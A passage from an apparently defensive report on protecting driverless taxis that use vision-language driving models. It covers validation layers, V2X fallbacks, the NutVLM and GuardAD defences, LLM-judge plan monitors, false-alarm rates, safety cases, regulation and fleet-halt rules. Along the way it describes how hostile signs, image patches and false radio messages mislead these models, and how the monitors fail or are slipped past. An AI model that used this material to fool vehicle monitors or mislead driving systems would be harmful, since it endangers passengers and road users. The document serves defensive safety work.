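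### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's taxis, for example, use a separate layer to check proposed paths. But Waymo also lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of its foundation model, so the layer may depend partly on information from the model it checks. In its account, Waymo doesn't specify which sensors the layer reads directly or what the layer does after rejecting a path.

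Two sets of recalls show that vehicles on the road can still follow hazardous paths. In the June 2026 recall, the software reportedly couldn't recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This time, cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Neither report mentions an attacker or explains why the validation layer let the paths through. The closed lanes may have been empty, so driving along them would have broken no rule about distance.

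### Where a safety layer fails

If the layer and the model share a camera and an image encoder, a patch that hides a pedestrian from one may also hide the pedestrian from the other. The example car's radar avoids this weakness, but a parked van can block the radar as well as the cameras.

The layer can also apply a correct rule to a wrong object list. Suppose a stationary car 15 metres ahead broadcasts a speed of 50 km/h, and the layer uses that figure. The layer calculates a required gap of only 7.2 metres and approves the path, although the taxi needs 19.3 metres. The layer should therefore measure speeds with its own radar and use radio messages only to increase caution.

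A path can also satisfy every rule and still be hazardous. Li and colleagues point out that safety layers based on distances and speeds aren't designed to catch errors of meaning, such as a misinterpreted direction or a hallucinated object.

Needless braking is another example. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee that a car doesn't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the rules don't hold the car responsible for a crash if another vehicle cuts in recklessly. The same paper notes that the responses the rules require can be quite harsh. When a false message makes the taxi brake hard, the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance, so an attacker can cause a rear-end collision without making the taxi break its following-distance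 rule.

The example taxi also needs a separate check for red lights, which its radar can't detect. A small traffic-light detector with its own camera and training data could keep the taxi at the stop line unless the detector and the driving model both read the light as green. If the detector misses 1% of green lights and the taxi meets 200 a day, the taxi will wait at a green light about twice a day.

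### Driving without V2X

A taxi that can drive safely without V2X doesn't have to determine whether every message is genuine, because the operator can let messages make it more cautious but never less. If an attacker jams the radio link, the taxi still drives as cautiously as its own sensor data warrants. A false all-clear message has no effect, and a false hazard report makes the taxi slow down gently.

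This requires the taxi to choose a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see:

v × delay + v² / 2b ≤ visible distance

If the taxi can see 20 metres round a bend and needs half a second to begin braking, it can drive at 49 km/h on a dry road, where it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 4, it has to slow to 39 km/h. A V2X report that the bend was clear might have let it continue at 50. Ignoring the report on the wet road adds about two seconds over a 100-metre bend, a small delay unless the operator bought the radio to save time.

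The fallback has to keep the car driving at least until it reaches a safe place to stop, because stopping immediately can also cause crashes, as happened in Wuhan.

### NutVLM: detecting altered images

A filter can remove a hostile pattern before it affects the model, but it first has to recognise the pattern. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, published such a filter in February. It works in three stages:

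1. A network tries to reconstruct the camera image. Large errors suggest an attack, because the network reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly.
2. If the errors are concentrated in one area, the software treats them as a patch and covers it in grey.
3. If they are spread across the image, the software may add corrective words to the model's prompt. It chooses the words by using CLIP to compare the image and the prompt.

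In the main tests, Dolphins, the driving model from the earlier image attacks, answered questions about recorded driving videos, and its answers did not control a car. The tests used Wang and colleagues' black-box attack at four strengths.

| Test on Dolphins | Without NutVLM | With NutVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 45.03 | 46.83 |
| Whole-image attack, strongest | 40.86 | 41.74 |
| Patch attack on signs, strongest | 50.86 | 53.64 |
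| Traffic-light questions, strongest whole-image attack | 59.03 | 54.77 |

The gains are small. Peng and colleagues report average improvements of 1.06 points for whole-image attacks and 3.83 points for patches, but both averages include normal images. Without those images, the average is 0.87 points across the four strengths of whole-image attack and 4.66 points for patches. The 4.89% in the paper's abstract equals the sum of 1.06 and 3.83, which come from separate tests with different scoring, so it doesn't describe the improvement in either test.

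The defence didn't lower the overall score on normal images, but under the strongest attack it made the answers about traffic lights worse. Those answers would matter more for driving a taxi than a better description of the weather. The detector's F1 score on driving images was 73.94%. The text doesn't include a separate false-alarm rate for normal driving images.

Adding the corrective words slowed processing from 0.46 to 0.44 images a second, or from about 2.2 to 2.3 seconds per image. The extra tenth of a second is small compared with the rest of the processing time, but the example car needs a complete path every tenth of a second.

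Peng and colleagues call the attack "adaptive" because its designers tailored it to driving systems, but those designers didn't know about NutVLM. The paper reports no attack built to get past NutVLM, so an assessor has no measurement of how well the filter works against an attacker who can study it.

### GuardAD: correcting unsafe decisions

GuardAD, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, published in May, doesn't try to recognise an attack. It tries to recognise an unsafe action:

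1. Perception software lists the road users and how they are moving.
2. Rules turn this list into constraints. If a cyclist is approaching in front, for instance, the car must slow down or stop.
3. Weighted rules combine evidence from the last four steps, so that a hazard can become apparent over time.
4. If the model's action breaks a constraint, GPT-4o writes the constraint as text, and the driving model answers again with this text in its prompt.

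For the third stage, the probability of a set of constraints is proportional to

exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

where w is a rule's weight and n is the number of times the recent evidence matches it. With an invented weight of 1, one match multiplies the odds of "slow down" by 2.7, and three matches multiply them by 20. A pedestrian who keeps moving towards the lane therefore counts for much more than one who does so in a single image.

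On videos of accidents, GuardAD lowered the "accident rate" of three driving models by an average of 32 percentage points. This rate is the share of cases in which GPT-4o judged that the model's answer would lead to an accident. On clean inputs, GuardAD also raised the score for ordinary driving questions by 3 points. The test didn't measure how often GuardAD revised an action that was already safe.

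Three existing attacks on one of the models, DriveLM, gave these results:

| Condition | DriveLM alone | DriveLM with GuardAD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64% | 36% |
| Under attack | 81–83% | 51–53% |

GuardAD made the model safer both with and without attacks, but the attacks still raised the accident rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, compared with 17 to 19 points without GuardAD. In the paper's table of these attacks, each of the 15 rates under attack differs from the matching rate without an attack by a whole number of points, although the rates are given to two decimal places. This is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. Zhang and colleagues didn't report an attack designed to defeat GuardAD.

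In closed-loop tests in CARLA, the share of successful routes rose from 8.46% to 12.32%. The paper describes this as a 45.6% improvement, but the car still failed on about 88% of routes. In another test, a person drove through a simulated pedestrian emergency, and the models then analysed the recordings. DriveLM alone would have had a collision in 13 of 20 trials and DriveLM with GuardAD in 8, a difference that could be due to chance.

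GuardAD increased average response time from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds for DriveLM and from 2.75 to 3.54 seconds for Dolphins. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6 to 11 metres during the added delay. The delay is longer than average when the model's first answer breaks a rule, because only then the model has to answer again, and this is when the car most needs a quick decision.

Asking the model again has another weakness. If a hostile sign caused the first wrong answer, the sign is still in view for the second. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that forced a cautious action, such as stopping, instead of asking again. This version lowered DriveLM's accident rate further, to 29%, but scored below the unprotected model on driving answers. Both versions also depend on correct perception, because a rule about pedestrians can't apply if the software misses the pedestrian.

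### Monitors that judge each plan

Other monitors use a language model as a judge. *Drive the Thoughts* checked whether Alpamayo 1.5's planned path matched its written explanation. The best version used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, with information about the lanes, and flagged 7 of 9 unsafe plans and 18 of 91 safe ones.

These figures cover only plans whose explanations people had judged reliable. A third of all the explanations were unreliable, often because they described something that wasn't in the scene. Of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set, 8 came with unreliable explanations. The test didn't include deliberate attacks.

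A judge also has to be fast. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds per check. Jev 1.14, a model that chooses among answers without writing text, took 0.10 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe plans. In their survey of vision-language-action safety, Li and colleagues warn that the time a monitor takes to diagnose a problem may allow a collision.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets the operator set a limit α on the share of unsafe paths that the monitor misses:

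P(no warning | path is unsafe) ≤ α

A stricter limit generally means more warnings about safe paths. Guarantees of this kind depend on new cases resembling those used to set up the monitor, and an attacker can create a case that doesn't. This monitor also uses the front-camera image, so a sign or patch that misleads the driving model may mislead the monitor too.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

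A filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds accurate. But if it checks ten inputs a second, the number of false alarms per hour is

10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36

The filter raises a false alarm every 100 seconds. If a taxi meets one real attack in 1,000 hours, it will have 36,000 false alarms for each attack. Braking hard at every false alarm would create far more danger than the filter could remove.

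To keep false alarms to one in 100 hours, the filter can make at most one error in 3.6 million checks. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm, and those hours need to include rain, darkness and low sun.

One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. Errors in successive images aren't independent, though, because glare that causes a false alarm will often still be there a tenth of a second later. If half the false alarms carry over to the next image, the rate falls from 36 an hour to about 18, whereas it would fall to one in 28 hours if errors were independent.

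Waiting for a second alarm also means missing more real problems. In one version of the *Drive the Thoughts* monitor, waiting raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches between explanation and path that the monitor caught fell from 88% to 60%.

The other remedy is to brake gently at first. Braking at 1.6 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second slows the taxi by only 0.6 km/h, so a single false alarm would hardly disturb a passenger or the driver behind. The taxi can brake harder if the alarms continue and its radar also detects an obstacle.

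### Choosing for the example car

| Defence | Attacks covered | Added delay | False alarms | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Any, but only up to the limit | Almost none | None, but the limits can block good manoeuvres | A wrong choice within the limits |
| Fixed message fields | Commands hidden in radio or other text | Small | None, but useful text may be lost | False values, and text in the camera's view |
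| Path check using radar | Any that steer the taxi towards an object the radar detects | Must fit within one planning cycle | Depend on the rule; 33 of 91 safe plans for a crude one | Red lights, closed lanes, needless braking |
| Driving without V2X | Jamming, late messages, false all-clears | None, but slower driving where the view is blocked | None | Gentle slowing for false hazards |
| NutVLM | Patches and altered images | About 0.1 s, on top of 2.2 s | Rate for normal driving not given | Attacks designed to get past it |
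| GuardAD | Unsafe actions that its rules cover | 0.4 to 0.8 s on average, on top of 1.4 to 2.8 s | Not measured | Wrong perception, or a model misled twice |
| Consistency monitor | Paths that contradict the explanation | 0.1 to 30 s, depending on the judge | 18 to 38 of 91 safe plans | Dangerous paths that match the explanation |

The operator should begin with the first four defences, which can work even against new attacks. It should also include the separate traffic-light detector from the start, because none of the four would reliably stop the taxi from running a red light, the attack with the highest risk value.

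The versions of NutVLM and GuardAD that their developers tested are too slow to check every path. The operator could still run them on recorded trips to find scenes that need closer testing. A false alarm would then take some of a reviewer's time but wouldn't make a taxi brake.

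## Deciding whether the vehicle may drive

Suppose the example car has the four defences that work without recognising an attack, plus the separate traffic-light detector, and its operator has test results for every channel. Someone still has to judge whether those results are good enough. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

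### A short safety case

A safety case states a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. The claim has to be specific enough for a test to contradict it. For the example car, it could be that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to mislead the car cause a dangerous manoeuvre when it drives in its service area at up to 50 km/h. "The taxi is secure" is too vague to test. The evidence in this table is invented.

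| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assessor knows every way to reach the model | The channel map, checked against the threat list in UN Regulation 155 | A source of text that nobody listed |
| 2. The model rarely acts on hostile input (weakest step) | No dangerous manoeuvre in 500 closed-loop runs with signs and patches designed against this model | An attack unlike those in the tests |
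| 3. If the model does act on it, another layer prevents harm | Track tests of the emergency brake; no missed red light in 3,000 runs of the detector | One cause that defeats both the model and the other layer |
| 4. The taxi drives safely without its radio | Runs with missing, late, replayed and false messages | A stop in a dangerous place |
| 5. The operator notices an attack before many taxis meet it | Drills with staged attacks | An attack that leaves no trace in the logs |

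The second step is the weakest because it uses tests of known attacks to predict how the model will respond to new ones. The 500 runs are also too few, because even with no failures they are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, six times the rate in the claim.

The third step makes up for part of this. The detector missed no red lights in 3,000 runs, so its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If the model and the detector fail independently, multiplying their limits gives a combined limit of six failures in a million attempts. But if one sign could mislead both, the evidence supports only the smaller of the two limits, 0.1%. That just meets the claim for red lights, provided the 3,000 runs included attacks on the detector.

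The claim does not hold for a false diversion into an empty oncoming lane, because neither the detector nor the radar-based layers would stop the taxi. The operator could require a remote helper's approval before the taxi crosses the centre line. Passengers would then wait at some genuine roadworks, and the operator would have to test what happens when the helper is wrong.

### What a clean test record supports

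If an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, the chance that it fails in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Independent runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

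If a developer fixes the model after a failure, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

Whether 0.6% is low enough depends partly on fleet size. If a hostile sign causes a dangerous manoeuvre on 0.6% of passes, a few taxis that together pass it three times a day have about a 2% daily chance of at least one such manoeuvre. A fleet that passes it 300 times a day has an 84% chance. Starting with a small fleet therefore gives the operator more time to notice a problem.

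The formula also assumes that the attacks in the test are a random sample of those the car will meet, but attackers search for attacks that work. Suppose one in 10,000 possible signs misleads the model every time. A tester who tries 500 signs at random has a 5% chance of finding such a sign. An attacker who tries 30,000 on a copy of the model has a 95% chance, and will then display only the sign that works. A tester who finds none will report an upper limit of 0.6%, even though the attacker's sign succeeds every time.

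Testers should report how many candidate signs they tried, how they searched and what access they had to the model. If a search of 30,000 candidates finds none that works, probably fewer than one in 10,000 signs of that kind work. The result doesn't cover patches, or signs found by a better search method.

### The rules in December 2026

The main vehicle rules require manufacturers to manage security or safety, but largely let them decide whether to test vehicles against hostile signs and text.

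| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Does it require tests of hostile input to an AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity | In force | Only if the maker's risk assessment leads to them |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, automated driving | 185 not yet in force; 26 needs national law | No specific test; the safety case could include one |
| China's GB 44495-2024, cybersecurity | In force for new vehicle types | No, but it prescribes tests of communications and updates |
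| EU Regulation 2022/1426, automated driving | In force, amended in March 2026 | It relies on traffic scenarios and the maker's safety case, not a named attack test |
| United States, federal rules | Makers certify their own vehicles | No |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary guidance | No mandatory test |

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a vehicle maker to have a security management certificate, which is valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. The maker must test its security measures before approval. The approval authority then checks a sample of them on a vehicle, focusing on risks the maker's assessment rated as high.

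The maker's own rating can therefore determine whether the authority tests an attack. The printed sign's risk value was 5 or 2, depending on the rating method, and with a 2 the authority might never test the car with a hostile sign.

It is also debatable whether the regulation covers posters. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a poster attacks neither the electronics nor the network. But it also requires makers to consider any other relevant risk. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to the security company VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

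In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on July 30, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The parallel Global Technical Regulation takes effect through national law. A country that decides it can't adopt the rules must explain why in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

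Both sets of rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The requirements summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) include simulation, track and road tests, but no specific attack on an AI model.

The new global rules for self-driving cars don't cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Assisted driving falls under a separate rule, UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex), which keeps the driver responsible for controlling the car.

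China's GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It prescribes more technical tests than Regulation 155, covering external connections, communications, software updates and data. These tests help assess the radio link, but they don't show how a driving model responds to a sign. China is also preparing a national rule for automated driving. Its representative told the UN group that the rule is based on the global text, with more detailed provisions.

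*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes. It defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. Its definition of operational safety covers missed detections, bad weather and foreseeable misuse, but doesn't mention deliberate attacks. An assessor could still argue that a model that follows instructions on a poster has a functional insufficiency, which the definition covers.

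The EU's small-series scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. In March 2026 the EU removed the limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). For taxis, the limit also restricts how quickly a maker can put vehicles with the same weakness on the road.

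The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Makers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. The agency is preparing voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases and testing, but none of the chapter titles GlobalAutoRegs lists mentions cybersecurity. NHTSA also sought to ease regulations for makers in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

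ISO 21448 covers hazards in systems that are working as designed, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun, and excludes cybersecurity threats. Its methods for finding dangerous scenes are still useful for security, because an attacker can recreate a scene in which the model already fails.

ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group has matched it and other frameworks to a catalogue of 23 AI risks, including data poisoning and insufficient test coverage. The group's draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists lack of robustness. The draft offers example practices but sets no threshold for passing.

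### Should approval depend on attack tests?

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, wants enforceable standards and wants the regulator or outside experts to assess each safety case independently. Otherwise, it argues, only the company that built a car decides whether it is safe. In its survey of US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% supported it somewhat. Such a test would miss the problem that CHAI exposed unless it included hostile signs, though Consumer Reports doesn't specifically ask for attack tests.

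The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, supports safety cases but opposes government review before release. It argues that US law doesn't provide for such review and that no country has the technical capacity to do it in the depth described in the UN text. It adds that delays could keep safer cars off the road. It prefers document audits, with enforcement focused on problems that appear after release. It warns that without a definition of "sufficient" testing, makers face endless testing.

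The UN text requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but both organisations object that nobody has defined how to measure this.

Governments also disagree about how to regulate AI in vehicles. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies build, test and update their AI, without special tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end models, whose decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and wants the UN group to consider specific requirements for them.

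The best argument for process audits is that a fixed attack test soon becomes outdated, because makers would train their models to pass it and attackers would switch to other attacks. Auditors can check that a company keeps looking for new attacks.

A company can have a good testing process and still produce a car that follows a hostile sign. The crash record can't show whether a car can resist attacks either, since nobody knows how many of the recorded crashes involved attacks.

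An attack test could instead fix the amount of effort, for example by giving an outside team the model, a simulator and four weeks. The car would fail if the team found an attack that repeatedly caused a dangerous manoeuvre with all the defences switched on. This would answer the industry's objection to endless testing. Most of the work could be done in simulation, and the team could use new methods each year. A pass would show only that this team found no such attack in four weeks, but for attacks that could kill someone, that is much better evidence than an audit alone.

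### After release

**Logging.** Regulation 155 requires vehicles to store data that investigators can use to analyse attacks, but it doesn't specifically mention a model's prompts. The example car should record all the model's inputs and outputs, its version and every intervention by another layer. A 2-kilobyte prompt ten times a second takes only 72 megabytes an hour. Images need far more space, so the car can keep the last minute of images and save it after hard braking, a rejected path or a disagreement between the model and the traffic-light detector. It should also save some random minutes, because a successful attack may cause none of these events.

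These logs contain passengers' speech and pictures of passers-by. The operator should restrict access and delete what it doesn't need.

Under Regulation 155, the maker must notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity performance. The authority may accept them or require another assessment. The developer should test each new version of the language model against every attack that worked before, then search for new ones, since retraining can remove one weakness and create another. The developer should also keep the previous version ready in case the update makes the car worse.

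When a device sends false radio messages, receivers can report it to the authority that issues certificates. In the American design, the authority can publish a list of certificates for receivers to reject. The European design relies mainly on refusing the device new certificates and letting the old ones expire. Under either design, if the device already holds certificates for the coming week, a receiver without an updated list could trust it for up to a week, so the limits on unconfirmed messages have to stay in place.

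Operators can also look for warning signs before a crash. The European Commission presented research to the UN group on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Neither measure would flag a taxi that ran a red light at an empty junction, so the operator should also count traffic violations.

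Regulation 155 requires makers to report on their monitoring, including any new attacks, at least once a year. That is too long to wait when other makers may use the same teacher model. An operator should therefore report a confirmed attack immediately to the authority and the model's supplier, without publishing the sign used in the attack.

In the United States, vehicle makers report certain crashes. NHTSA (2026) has asked to continue this reporting for three years with streamlined requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the distance driven, any use of remote assistance and whether the car was outside its permitted conditions. The industry alliance worries about duplicate reports and about trivial injuries counting as serious. Adding a field for suspected hostile input to the reports would take little work and would let a regulator notice similar incidents at different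 companies.

### When to stop the taxis

The operator should set the conditions for a halt before the first trip, when there is no pressure to keep the service running. These are reasonable conditions for the example car:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Hostile input makes the current model run a red light or drive at a pedestrian despite the other layers, on the road or in a realistic test | No new trips for any taxi with that model |
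| Three unexplained dangerous manoeuvres at one place in a day | Route all taxis away from it and inspect the site |
| The emergency brake, path check or traffic-light detector fails | That taxi stops at the nearest safe place |
| The model or the software around it doesn't match the signed release | That taxi doesn't start; several cases halt the fleet |
| An intruder may control the operator's servers or update keys | Block updates and remote advice, and end the service using onboard systems |
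| Logging fails | That taxi finishes its trip and doesn't start another |
| Someone misuses trusted V2X credentials | Ignore radio messages and continue without them |

The threshold of three manoeuvres comes from a calculation. Suppose a taxi makes an unexplained dangerous manoeuvre once in 10,000 passes through a junction, and the fleet passes each of 1,000 junctions 300 times a day. Each junction would then average 0.03 such manoeuvres a day. By chance alone, two would happen at the same junction on the same day about once every two days, but three only about once every 230 days. Three at one junction in a day are therefore unlikely to be chance, although the cause could be a faded road marking rather than an attack. If one of the manoeuvres injures someone, the operator shouldn't wait for two more before acting.

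A fleet halt shouldn't make every taxi stop where it is, because that can block roads, as it did in Wuhan. If the taxis can still drive safely with their remaining systems, they should finish or shorten their trips, let passengers out and park. Otherwise they should leave the traffic lane before stopping, if they can. The UN group hasn't settled this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in July 2026 it postponed work on cases where a car's choice of stopping place contributes to a collision.

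The halt command is a target because an intruder who can send it could block a city's streets with stopped taxis. Two staff members should have to approve the command, and each taxi should check its signature and time stamp. The operator also has to rehearse the halt with the mobile network switched off.

Before restarting, the operator should reproduce the failure, correct it and search the corrected model for attacks again. Someone outside the development team should then approve the new safety case. If investigators can't find the cause, a week without incidents is a poor reason to restart, because the attacker may have taken down the sign that caused the failure.
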